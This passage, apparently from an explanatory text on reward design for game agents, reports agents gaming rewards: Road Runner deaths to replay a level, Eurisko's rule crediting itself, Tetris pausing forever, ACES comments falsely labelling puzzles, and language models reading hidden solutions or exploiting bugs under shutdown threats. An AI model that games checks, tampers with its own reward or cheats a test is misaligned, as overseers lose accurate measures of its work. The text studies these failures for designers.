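Kostrikov and colleagues repaired the method by letting it learn a reward for the state after the end, as if the agent stayed there for ever. If that reward is r_end, the last step is worth

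r_T + γ·r_end / (1 − γ)

and the classifier can learn whether the expert's episodes normally end there. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out a cost: the game becomes an endless one, and the programmer has to add the extra states.

A designer who writes a reward by hand can apply the same idea with simple arithmetic. In the example where living gives a reward of 0.1 per step and winning gives 8, the designer could treat a winner as still receiving 0.1 on every later step. This adds 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to the value of winning, for a total of 17.9, compared with 10 for living forever. An agent that dies still receives nothing afterwards, so it has a reason to survive until it can win.

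### Hiders who ran away

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, staying out of sight counts as survival for the hiders. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls, where one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. On each step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps, but the first 96 are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and no agent gets a reward, so a hider can earn at most 144.

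The reward does not require hiders to stay nearby. Dharna and colleagues report that when the space had no boundary, the hiders ran away for ever, holding a wall behind them, and always won. A summary of OpenAI's findings on the technology site Packt Hub describes hiders running endlessly with a box, but only "in rare cases". The accounts may refer to different versions of the game.

The team added walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applied only once, a hider that ran away and stayed hidden would still earn 134 out of 144. The penalty therefore probably has to apply on every step the hider spends outside, so that it outweighs the reward of 1 per step.

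Inside the boundary, the same simple reward taught the agents a great deal. Baker and colleagues describe this sequence:

1. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in by using ramps.
3. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.
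4. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" on it to the shelter.
5. The hiders learned to lock every box before building.

The main difference from NetHack is that the seekers learn. A NetHack agent can stay safe on the first level because the monsters there never learn, but in hide-and-seek every hiding method stopped working once the seekers learned to counter it. The layout also affected how many stages the agents went through. With one hider, one seeker and no walls, there were only two, and the hiders again ran away using boxes as shields.

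The survival reward is also a poor measure of skill when opponents are learning too. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against judging progress by reward alone, and tested the agents on separate tasks such as remembering a location or building a shelter around an object.

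In one variant of the game, hiders could also earn extra reward from food near the centre, but only while all of them were hidden. Whenever a hider ate the food, more appeared elsewhere within a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The reward for food was the same both times, but the larger fort was harder to build, and the hiders could earn a reliable reward without it.

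### Dying to replay a level

Dying can also earn an agent more points. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had also seen, in which the agent kills itself at exactly the right moment to repeat part of Level 1. It has already mastered that level and earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to learn.

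The obvious remedy is a penalty for dying. Saunders and colleagues tried a penalty 15,000 points larger than the best return their agents had ever achieved, so that no later gain could make up for a death. The agent died much less often, but the deaths never stopped, and at times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly.

Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause in the simpler game of Pong, where they had penalised the agent for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept varying between about one in a billion and three in ten. When they switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action, it stopped attempting the move. They concluded that the agent was forgetting. An agent that avoids a mistake collects no new examples of it, and later training can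 overwrite what it has learned. The agent then has to make the mistake again to relearn how bad it is.

A penalty for dying can be large enough in theory and still fail because the agent forgets it. The worked examples above cannot reveal this problem because they compare the values of policies. Some algorithms also limit the penalty. The one that Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders reduces every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a single death can't outweigh the rewards from the rest of the game.

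The alternative was to prevent the deaths. A person watched the agent for the first 4.5 hours and blocked any move about to kill it on Level 1. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. Without oversight, the agent died on Level 1 about 5 times in every 1,000 frames. The final version of the network reduced this to about once in every 10,000 frames, and the agent earned much more reward than the one with the penalty.

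An earlier version of the network had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network had presumably been trained on too few examples of that position to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Their method requires someone to recognise a fatal move just before it happens, which is easy in Road Runner but would be much harder in NetHack, where a fatal mistake may come hundreds of turns before the death.

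### Survival that nobody rewarded

Agents sometimes learn to avoid death without any reward for staying alive. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with a curiosity reward for reaching situations the agent failed to predict. They also hid the end of each episode from the learning algorithm, so dying only sent the agent back to the start of the game. The agents still tended to avoid dying because returning to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well, gave them little reward.

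Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded almost the opposite. Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has met so far in the episode, and its reward for a new state s is

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives to that state. The agent thus earns more in familiar situations. In Tetris, the pile of blocks grows into new and unfamiliar shapes unless the player clears rows, so the agent learned to clear them. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs.

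Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, give a more general reason to expect such behaviour. Suppose Pac-Man can either let a ghost catch him, which leads to a game-over state, or escape and later settle in any of three other states. If the four final states are given random rewards, each is equally likely to have the highest, so for an agent that cares about the distant future, being caught is best in only one case out of four. The more states the agent can reach by staying alive, the smaller this share is. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in games with suitable symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open, which usually means staying alive.

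In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) define a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its own program unchanged. They compare it with an idealised reinforcement learner that can alter its own inputs and so give itself the highest possible reward on every step. Once the learner does this, nothing in the world can increase its reward, but damage to its program could still end that reward. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the learner behaves exactly like the survival agent. This theoretical result assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and can tamper with its reward.

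### Objections to calling this a drive

The game agents learn to avoid death only because of what happens to follow it. They don't have a drive to survive in the ordinary sense, which would make them avoid death in many different situations, even when that interfered with their other goals.

The curious agent stays alive because death returns it to a familiar screen. If death led to a new level each time, the same reward would presumably teach it to die. By contrast, dying early could become the best policy for an agent that minimises surprise if the game stayed on a motionless game-over screen, because every step there would look the same. The Road Runner agent did learn to die when dying increased its reward.

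In a game like Tetris, where each square is either full or empty, p(s) can't exceed 1, so the reward log p(s) is never positive. If the episode ended at the first loss, an agent could avoid further negative rewards by losing quickly.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues describes the best policies across a collection of reward functions, not the policies a training algorithm will find, and designers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem also assumes that the game-over state can have any reward, like every other state. In most training programs the reward after the end is always zero, so if every ordinary step has a negative reward, ending the game quickly can be best for a very large class of rewards.

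These objections concern the explanation for why an agent avoids endings, but the behaviour can cause trouble whatever the reason. A designer may want an agent to resign a lost game or sacrifice itself for its team, and an agent that avoids endings will do neither. The explanation still helps the designer decide what to change. The curious agent has no separate wish to live, so the designer can change the screen that follows a death or the reward for novelty.

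### Telling a language model that its existence is at stake

A designer can give a language model its survival reward in words. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models more likely to cheat. The five models tested were GPT-5-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, and they played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle.

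Each model could also access a simulated file system, where the researchers had hidden the solution and placed a copy of the game's code with a deliberate bug. In Wordle, for example, the program padded guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. Software recorded a hack whenever a model opened the solution file or used the bug.

Roth and colleagues varied the prompt in two ways, with three wordings of each version:

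| What varied | Versions of the prompt | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to win | Win the game; win for a reward and avoid punishment; win or another model will replace you | Little change overall, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure |
| Rules | No special instruction; follow the rules; don't use hacks or unintended behaviour | Less hacking with stricter instructions in all five models, but never none |

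In one version of the strongest threat, the model read that if it failed or played too slowly, "you will be shut down and replaced by a different model". This made only a marginal difference. Roth and colleagues call the result for Claude and Gemini counterintuitive and in need of further investigation. The prompts that mentioned punishment also penalised mistakes, which may have made some models more cautious.

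The experiment could have missed a small effect. Each model played 10 games of each puzzle for each kind of prompt, or 30 in all. If a model hacked in 30% of them, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a 10-point change in a single model.

Puzzle difficulty had a clearer effect. Most models hacked more often as the researchers reduced the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, or raised the number of Tower of Hanoi disks from three to seven. Hacking also varied widely between models. In a broader test on 21 games, Roth and colleagues measured the share of three-game runs with at least one hack. Averaged over four kinds of hack, this share ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.5% and GPT-5-Codex at 23.3%.

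Not every recorded hack was a deliberate attempt to cheat. The prompt allowed the models to use the file system, and without the stricter instructions, it put no files off limits. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open the solution out of curiosity. But some models called the bug a cheat in their written reasoning and then used it.

The experiment provides little evidence about what training with a survival reward would do, because the threat was only a sentence in the prompt, no model lost anything by failing, and the models may have recognised the situation as a test. The practical result for someone writing prompts for a game agent is that an explicit ban on hacks reduced cheating in every model, while a threat to the model's existence had no consistent effect.

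## Programs that weigh and score their own results

A designer who rewards survival sets only one or two numbers. Other designers set almost none and let the program work out how much each feature of the game should count. This avoids the guesswork behind the reward tables for Dota 2 and Pokémon Red. But a program free to choose its own weights can give itself a good score for anything, so something the program can't change has to tie its score to real success. For this, a checkers program from the 1950s used one fixed weight, a program from the early 1980s used simulated battles, a Nintendo-playing program from 2013 used a recording of a person playing, and DeepMind's Quake III agents used matches won.

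### Checkers with one fixed weight

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that improved its own scoring of board positions. The program chose moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions at the end of each line of play. It assumed the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces, control of the centre and freedom to move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece difference, and the program used 16 of them at a time and had to find their weights.

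To adjust the weights, the program needed some way of telling whether a score had been right, and the only measure available was the score that Samuel wanted to improve. He got round this by using the look-ahead. The further ahead a program searches, the less its scoring has to be accurate, because the positions it reaches show more plainly who is winning. The program therefore checked its scores against its own later ones:

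1. On its turn, it scored the current position and saved the result.
2. After its move and the opponent's reply, it searched ahead from the new position and took the score that this search produced.
3. If the later score was higher, the saved one had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and features that had counted against it deserved less. If the later score was lower, the opposite applied.

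The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of the difference. It gave larger weights to features with higher correlations. After every move it marked the feature with the lowest correlation, and when a feature had eight marks, the program replaced it with one from the reserve list.

The Q-value learners in the section on shaping correct their estimates in much the same way, but their formula includes a reward r from the game, and Samuel's does not. His program only adjusts its weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones, and a useless score can satisfy that condition perfectly. If the weights drifted until every position scored 5, the saved score and the later score would always be equal, so the program would make no corrections and would choose its moves at random. Samuel admits the problem in a footnote, where he writes that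 the program might otherwise save a feature as pointless as the number of squares on the board.

Samuel's safeguard was to make the program include the difference in pieces in its score, at a weight it could not change. A king counted as one and a half ordinary pieces. Losing a piece changes this term whatever the other weights are, so the program can't keep its scores consistent from move to move by scoring every position the same. It can then weight the other features by how well they predict which side is about to gain pieces. Samuel regarded the term as part of the program's instructions. He notes that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at that.

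Winning had little direct influence on the weights. If the difference between two scores was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss, the program counted it four times as heavily, but otherwise it learned to get ahead in pieces. A lead in pieces is a good proxy for winning in checkers, where nearly every game ends with one side losing all its pieces.

### What happened in self-play

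The program practiced by playing as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead at the end, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three marks the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero.

Samuel explains the reset as a way to escape local peaks, where every small change makes play worse although better weights exist elsewhere. The reset may also have helped when the weights gave consistent scores that had little to do with winning. Such weights would produce no corrections, so only losing games could cause them to change.

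The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed. In four successive groups of seven games, Alpha won three, six, five and two. These counts are a poor measure of skill, because Beta improved whenever Alpha did. People who played against the program thought it "tricky but beatable" during the third group and better than average during the last, when Alpha was losing most of its games to Beta.

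Part of the trouble was that a position could turn out better than expected just because the opponent had blundered, and the program then credited its own features. Samuel made the corrections smaller when a position turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse. He also introduced a new feature every 32 moves instead of every 8, and let Beta adopt Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were far steadier. The two series aren't strictly comparable, because a programming error had switched off Beta's updates for part of the second one.

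To judge the program without relying on its own score, Samuel used published games by checkers masters. At each position he counted the legal moves that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated above it (H), and calculated

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

If the program rates seven moves below the master's and one above, C is 0.75. Complete agreement gives 1, and a program that rates moves at random averages about 0. He used C to pick the fixed weights for another version of the program, and the candidates scored from 0.2 to about 0.6. The learning version did not use the masters' moves to train its weights, so C is an early independent measure.

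The other version learned by storing positions with their scores, but scoring winning positions highly wasn't enough to make it win. In checkers, two kings against one is nearly always a win. Once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every move led to another winning position, so the scores didn't distinguish the move that would finish the game. Samuel fixed this by reducing each score slightly for every move between the current position and the scored one. The program then took the shortest route to a win when it was ahead and delayed losing when it was behind. Discounting serves the same purpose in reinforcement learning.

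### Eurisko's battles and its bookkeeping

Samuel never found a satisfactory way for his program to invent features. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described an attempt to have a program, Eurisko, discover new concepts and new rules of thumb for making discoveries. Eurisko stored every concept and rule as a record with named entries, including Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. When several rules applied to a task, it tended to prefer those with higher Worth.

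Eurisko's best-known application was the science-fiction war game Traveller. In the tournament version, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet, following more than 100 pages of rules about armour, weapons, fuel and agility. Lenat added 146 concepts for this game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and changed the worth values according to the results, a process that the science writer George Johnson likens to natural selection.

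For example, the worth Eurisko recorded for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because a fleet could cheaply buy enough armour to make its ships immune to them. Eurisko also drew from these defeats the general rule that a weapon that can't hit anything at one of the ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat calls this a good rule that came from a mistake. Energy guns have no effect at long range, but they were losing because of the armour. This is the credit assignment problem again, since Eurisko could tell from the battles that a fleet with energy guns lost, but not which fact about the guns was responsible.

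Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers had changed the rules, again in 1982. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen anyone play it before the first tournament. The wins were an independent measure, and they show that the simulated battles resembled real ones closely enough to be useful, but not how much of the success came from the worth values and how much from the 146 concepts that Lenat chose.

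The same record contained another number, which measured how useful the concept had been to the program's own research. For energy guns, it fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing them with other weapons and found nothing of interest. This number depended on the program's own records of things like processor time and successful analogies, so battle results could not correct it.

Eurisko's most famous failure arose in this bookkeeping. Eurisko credited rules for the discoveries that carried their names. One new rule looked for new discoveries with high worth and added its own name to the record of who had made them, so its own worth kept climbing towards the maximum. The rule affected only the record of success, not fleets or any other subject of study, so this was reward tampering in the sense used earlier. The rules could change nearly all of Eurisko's code, including any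 ordinary safeguard, so the repair was to keep a small layer of code that they could not change.

Eurisko produced rules by modifying existing ones and kept those with high worth scores, so a rule that raised its own score would survive whatever else it did, without any intent to cheat. The results of the simulated battles were harder to distort this way, because a rule couldn't make a ship win by changing a stored value.

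### Finding progress in a game's memory

A program can also infer what counts as progress from watching someone play. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a real program that does this for games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, although the paper was published at a humorous conference. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games keep facts such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly, for little more than a minute for Super Mario Bros., and assumed that winning means certain bytes go up.

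A single byte often isn't enough. Super Mario Bros. stores the current world in one byte and the level within that world in another. After World 1-4 comes World 2-1, so the level byte falls from 4 to 1 although the player has advanced. The solution is to compare the world first and look at the level only if the worlds are equal, as a dictionary compares first letters before second letters. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic ordering*. The program builds one as follows:

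1. Start with an empty list of bytes.
2. Find all pairs of successive frames that the current list can't tell apart. With an empty list, that means every pair.
3. Among the remaining bytes, keep those that never fall within any of these pairs and rise within at least one.
4. Pick one of them at random, add it to the end of the list and repeat until no byte qualifies.

If a recording of Mario continues into World 2, the level byte can't come first on the list because its value drops when World 2 begins. Once the world byte is on the list, that drop no longer matters, and the level byte can be added after it.

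Mario sometimes has to step back to get round an obstacle, so an ordering that holds for the whole recording leaves out useful bytes such as his position. The program therefore makes 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from samples of every 100th, 250th or 1,000th frame. Some of these are nearly meaningless, and each ordering gets a weight according to how well it tracks the recording. The program lists all the different values that the ordering took, sorts them, and describes each frame by its place in the list, from 0 for the lowest to almost 1 for the highest. Call this number v. The weight is the sum of all the changes in v from one frame to the next. As with potential-based shaping, the terms in between cancel, which leaves

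weight = v(last frame) − v(first frame)

An ordering that rises from near 0 to near 1 over the recording has a weight close to 1. If the calculated weight is negative, the program sets it to 0 and ignores the ordering.

### A bug that looked like bad search

For a long time the program calculated this sum wrongly. It started from an imaginary frame before the first one, where v was 0, and so counted the starting value as a gain. Suppose an ordering falls from 0.8 to 0.1 during the recording. Its weight should be 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the program should ignore it. The error made the weight (0.8 − 0) + (0.1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so an ordering that had mostly fallen while a person played well counted in favour of a move.

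In World 1-2, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins and then stayed there, hopping against a wall until time ran out. Murphy thought the program was failing to plan ahead, so he spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computer time on the search procedure, and added a way to go back and revise earlier moves, which didn't help. He noticed the error in the weights only when he wrote up the formula for his paper. With the weights corrected, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level at the first attempt, but then jumped into the first pit in World 1-3.

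A designer whose agent gets stuck should therefore check how many points the agent gets for being stuck before trying to improve it. Murphy could have caught the error in a minute by printing the positively weighted orderings whose values fell during his own recording.

### What the search did with the score

The program searched for good moves rather than training a policy. It ran the game in an emulator, which can save and restore the console's state, so it could try out possible futures before choosing a move. It kept 40 long sequences of button presses, built from short pieces of the recording, and used their openings as candidates for the next ten frames. It played each candidate followed by each of the long sequences, then compared memory at the end with memory at the start. A candidate scored well if heavily weighted orderings went up in some of these futures. The program then played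 the best candidate, replaced the worst sequences and repeated the process. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

Murphy tuned everything on Super Mario Bros. and ran the other games with the same settings.

| Game | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finishes World 1-1 every time and usually 1-2, but keeps dying in 1-3 | Progress is mostly movement to the right |
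| Adventure Island | Finishes several levels | The same |
| Bubble Bobble | Reaches level 5, further than the recording | Unclear, and Murphy was surprised that it worked |
| Pac-Man | Dies on the first level with 13 dots left | None of the futures reached the remaining dots |
| The Karate Kid | Loses in the final round of the first tournament | Winning means lowering the opponent's health, and the program tracks only bytes that rise |
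| Color a Dinosaur | Colours two dinosaurs, apparently at random | The game has no goal |
| Tetris | Completes no lines | Placing a piece anywhere earns a few points |

A game of Tetris ends when the pile of blocks reaches the top. The program dropped its blocks quickly and badly, presumably because each one raised the score a little. Just before the last block would have ended the game, the program paused it and never resumed.

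Murphy suggests that similar pauses in Bubble Bobble happen because some bytes keep rising while the game is paused, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, so a paused game probably counts as modest progress. This would also explain the pause in Tetris. Every future in which play continued led to the end of the game, when many values would presumably drop, whereas pausing let a few counters rise and none fall. The program could pause because Murphy had used that button to get through the menus in his recording.

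The program did not avoid losing in general. In Mario it jumped into pits, apparently because the orderings did not include the number of lives and a death set it back only a short distance. In Bubble Bobble it gave up lives early on because dying quickly returned the character to its starting corner. It paused or died depending on which left more bytes with higher values.

The measure is tied to success through a person's play, so it is only as good as the assumption that whatever rose while the person played is worth raising. Clocks and music counters rise during play just as the score does. One remedy would be to record the game with nobody at the controls and discard every ordering that still rises. Murphy also thinks a recording of someone dying would help, though he avoided using one to keep the method simple.

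### Weights selected by matches won

Samuel's and Murphy's programs did not learn directly from winning. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and his colleagues at DeepMind presented agents for Quake III Arena. The researchers used wins to choose the reward weights and trained the agents with those weights. The agents played capture the flag, in which two teams each guard a flag and score by carrying the other team's flag to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their starting area. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

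One result every five minutes is a sparse reward, so each agent also had an internal reward, a weighted sum of 13 events:

- the agent, a teammate or an opponent picks up, captures or returns a flag (nine events)
- the agent tags an opponent who is carrying a flag, or one who isn't
- an opponent tags the agent while it is carrying a flag, or while it isn't

Each of the 30 agents in training had its own weights for these events. Within a match, an agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect more of its internal reward. Across many matches, the training program used *population-based training*. It compared how often the agents won, and when one did much worse than another, it copied the stronger agent's network and event weights to the weaker one. It then made small random changes to the copied event weights.

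Self-set weights are safe to use here because the levels are separate. Suppose one agent gives itself 100 for every tag, collects 5,000 in a match and loses, while another gives itself 1 for a capture, collects 3 and wins. Selection by internal reward would favour the first agent, and after a few rounds all the weights would be enormous. Selection by matches won ignores both totals and keeps the second agent, so an agent can't improve its chances of being selected just by raising its own weights.

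In the team's comparison, agents that practised against themselves with a reward only for winning did poorly, and agents with a fixed, hand-chosen set of event rewards did better. The full system did best, and in a tournament with 40 human players it won more often than the strong human players. The full system also had a more elaborate memory and a varied set of opponents, so the evolved weights can't be the only reason for its lead over the agents with hand-chosen rewards.

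The scheme needs wins to select by. Capture the flag nearly always has a winner, even between beginners. In NetHack, none of the 30 agents would ever win by ascending, so the outer level would have to select by a proxy such as depth. The proxy's faults would then distort the weights instead of the moves. Selection also needs a great many matches, because one win or loss is weak evidence about a set of 13 weights.

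In 2025, DeepMind researchers published a method in *Nature* for learning the learning rule itself. Agents make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and the rule determines how these predictions and the policy change with experience. An outer level of learning adjusts the rule so that agents in many different games collect more of the reward the games provide. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. The method optimizes the games' own rewards, so it can't correct them, and on a game like CoastRunners it would presumably make an agent learn to circle more efficiently.

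### What a weighted sum can't express

Samuel's program, Murphy's program and the Quake III agents all used weighted sums, but some goals can't be expressed that way, whatever the weights are. Suppose an agent has to protect two villages of ten houses each, and the designer wants neither village to be wiped out. The agent has three plans.

| Plan | Houses saved in the east | Houses saved in the west |
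|---|---|---|
| Defend the east | 10 | 0 |
| Defend the west | 0 | 10 |
| Split the defence | 4 | 4 |

The designer prefers the last plan, which splits the defence. If the eastern houses have a weight of w and the western ones a weight of 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Since w and 1 − w can't both be below 0.5, one of the one-sided plans always scores at least 5, so no choice of w makes the agent split its defence. Neither tuning the weights by hand nor evolving them would solve this. On an easier map where the split saved six houses in each village, the agent would choose it under equal weights, so a designer who tested the reward there would see no sign of the problem.

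Limits like those of Roy and colleagues don't help if they apply to averages. An agent that tosses a coin before each game to choose which village to defend saves an average of five houses in each, but one village is destroyed in every game. The designer has to score each game before taking the average, for example by counting only the houses saved in the village that fared worse. Defending only one village then scores 0, and splitting the defence scores 4.

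Samuel had another solution, which kept the sum but added features that combine two simpler features and equal 1 only when both meet a condition. With a weight of 1 per house, the plans score 10, 10 and 8. Adding a combined feature worth 3 when each village has at least four houses left raises the split plan's score from 8 to 11.

A weighted sum can always put one quantity ahead of another only if the less important one has an upper limit. Murphy's rule that any later world beats any earlier one can be written as 256 × world + level because the level is stored in a byte, which never exceeds 255. World 1-4 scores 260 and World 2-1 scores 513. Without an upper limit, enough small rewards outweigh any large one, whatever the weights, as healing outweighed winning in the reward budget.

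Combined features solve the village problem only if someone thinks of the right combination. Samuel had 27 simple features, which make 351 pairs, and four ways of combining each pair gave 1,404 possible terms. His program could work with only a small fraction of them at a time, so he chose which ones to put on the list.

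## Language-model agents that judge their own play

Samuel had to choose the features his program could weigh. With a language model as the judge, a designer can describe a task in ordinary words, show the model what happened and ask whether the attempt succeeded. The model has already learned a good deal about many games, so it can often judge tasks for which nobody has written a scoring formula.

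Such a judge can do three jobs. It can mark a task as finished, so that the agent moves on. It can compare two moments of play, and a training program can turn many such comparisons into a reward. It can also score whole attempts, which can determine what the agent practises next. In each job the judge has only the evidence the designer gives it, which is always incomplete.

| Job | What the judge typically sees | What it can miss |
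|---|---|---|
| Declare a task finished | A text description of the game state, sometimes with the agent's own summary | Facts missing from the description, and mistakes in the summary |
| Compare two moments | Two short messages from the game | The map, the character's health and what led to the message |
| Score an attempt | Screenshots or video | Anything the game doesn't display |

### Declaring a task finished

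*Voyager* (2023) describes a GPT-4-based agent that explored Minecraft, an open-world game about gathering materials and building things. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a pickaxe, and wrote a program to carry it out. Under a separate prompt, GPT-4 then judged whether the task was complete from a text description of the character's state, including its inventory. If the task wasn't complete, GPT-4 suggested what to change. The agent saved programs that passed in a library of skills for later use. Because the agent chose its own tasks as it played, nobody could have written the success tests by hand in advance.

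Without this self-verification, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items. The item count came from the game, not the judge, so the drop is good evidence that the judge was useful. The judge still made mistakes. For example, it sometimes did not treat string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

A judge that relies on the inventory can also credit an agent with an item it hasn't crafted. Dharna and colleagues describe Minecraft agents from OpenAI that learned to click on an item in the game's recipe book and close the inventory before the game had laid out the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent hadn't crafted it and couldn't use it. The reward program, which was ordinary code, counted this as a success. A language model that saw the same inventory would presumably have made the same mistake.

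*PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar design for Pokémon Red. A planning agent sets tasks and an execution agent carries them out. A critique agent then receives the task, the resulting game state and a summary of what the execution agent did, and decides whether the task succeeded. For example, if the task was to walk from coordinate (1,5) to (6,10), the critique agent checks whether the player has arrived and, if not, orders another attempt.

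Liu and colleagues had built only the part that fights battles when they published the design. It won 80.8% of its encounters with wild Pokémon, but that figure doesn't measure how well the critique agent works. The walking example doesn't need a language model, since one line of code can compare two coordinates. A model would be more useful for a task like "get the team ready for the next gym", but that task has no exact target to check against.

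The summary is a further weakness because it lets the execution agent pass its own mistakes on to the judge. Dharna and colleagues report a case of this from ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each required. In one test, the writing model began to add comments claiming that simple code needed advanced skills, and the labelling model copied the claims. The system appeared to have produced a wide variety of puzzles, but most of its output was irrelevant code with false labels. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model the code without the comments. A designer of a game agent could likewise give the judge the game state without the summary.

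### Scoring videos and choosing the next task

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of the language model Gemini with extra training on gameplay. Commercial games rarely let outside programs read their internal state, so the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, had a model judge the agent from video. The system practises as follows:

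1. A Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the task setter uses the scores to pick skills that need more practice.

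The researchers adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small collection. Comparing pairs can show whether the judge puts attempts in the right order, but not what score should count as success. If the judge scored every attempt 10 points higher, it would agree with people on just as many pairs, but more attempts would pass the threshold of 50.

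The team first tested the method on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a survival game that SIMA 2 had not played in its earlier training. The tasks included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

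The same model produced these scores and the training reward, so the scores can't show how much of the gain was real. The comparison with people is especially doubtful because the rubric penalizes unnecessary actions, and only the agent had trained on it.

A better test came after the agent had practised tasks that Gemini set. A person gave it step-by-step instructions for working through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence in which players unlock new tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the version without the practice and built a shelter within an hour. This result doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, because anyone can check in the game whether the shelter was built. But it shows only that the agent had learned skills, because a person was still deciding what to do next.

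The team also had the agent practise in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores improved on most of the new tasks. This makes it unlikely that the agent had only memorised the city scenes, but it could still have learned habits that the judge scores too highly.

Using the scores to choose tasks can make such errors worse. SIMA 2 was initially poor at using ASKA's crafting menu, and the task setter gave it extra practice until it improved. If the judge had wrongly scored those early attempts as successes, the scores would not have led the task setter to assign the extra practice.

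SIMA 2's main evaluation used on-screen game text, data from the team's own research environments, and five human ratings per video. Some tests required the text to stay on screen for several seconds, and others allowed the agent only a few more actions after completing the task. These rules help distinguish an agent that recognises it has finished from one that happens to pass through the right situation.

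### Turning preferences into a reward

Saying which of two results is better is often easier than giving either of them a score. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used this to build a reward for NetHack. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The method had three stages:

1. The researchers collected messages from games played by an ordinary learning agent. They showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which message suggested better progress. The model could also answer that neither did.
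2. They trained a small neural network to give each message a number r that matched these answers.
3. They trained a new NetHack agent with those numbers as its reward, sometimes together with the game's own reward.

The second stage assumes that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

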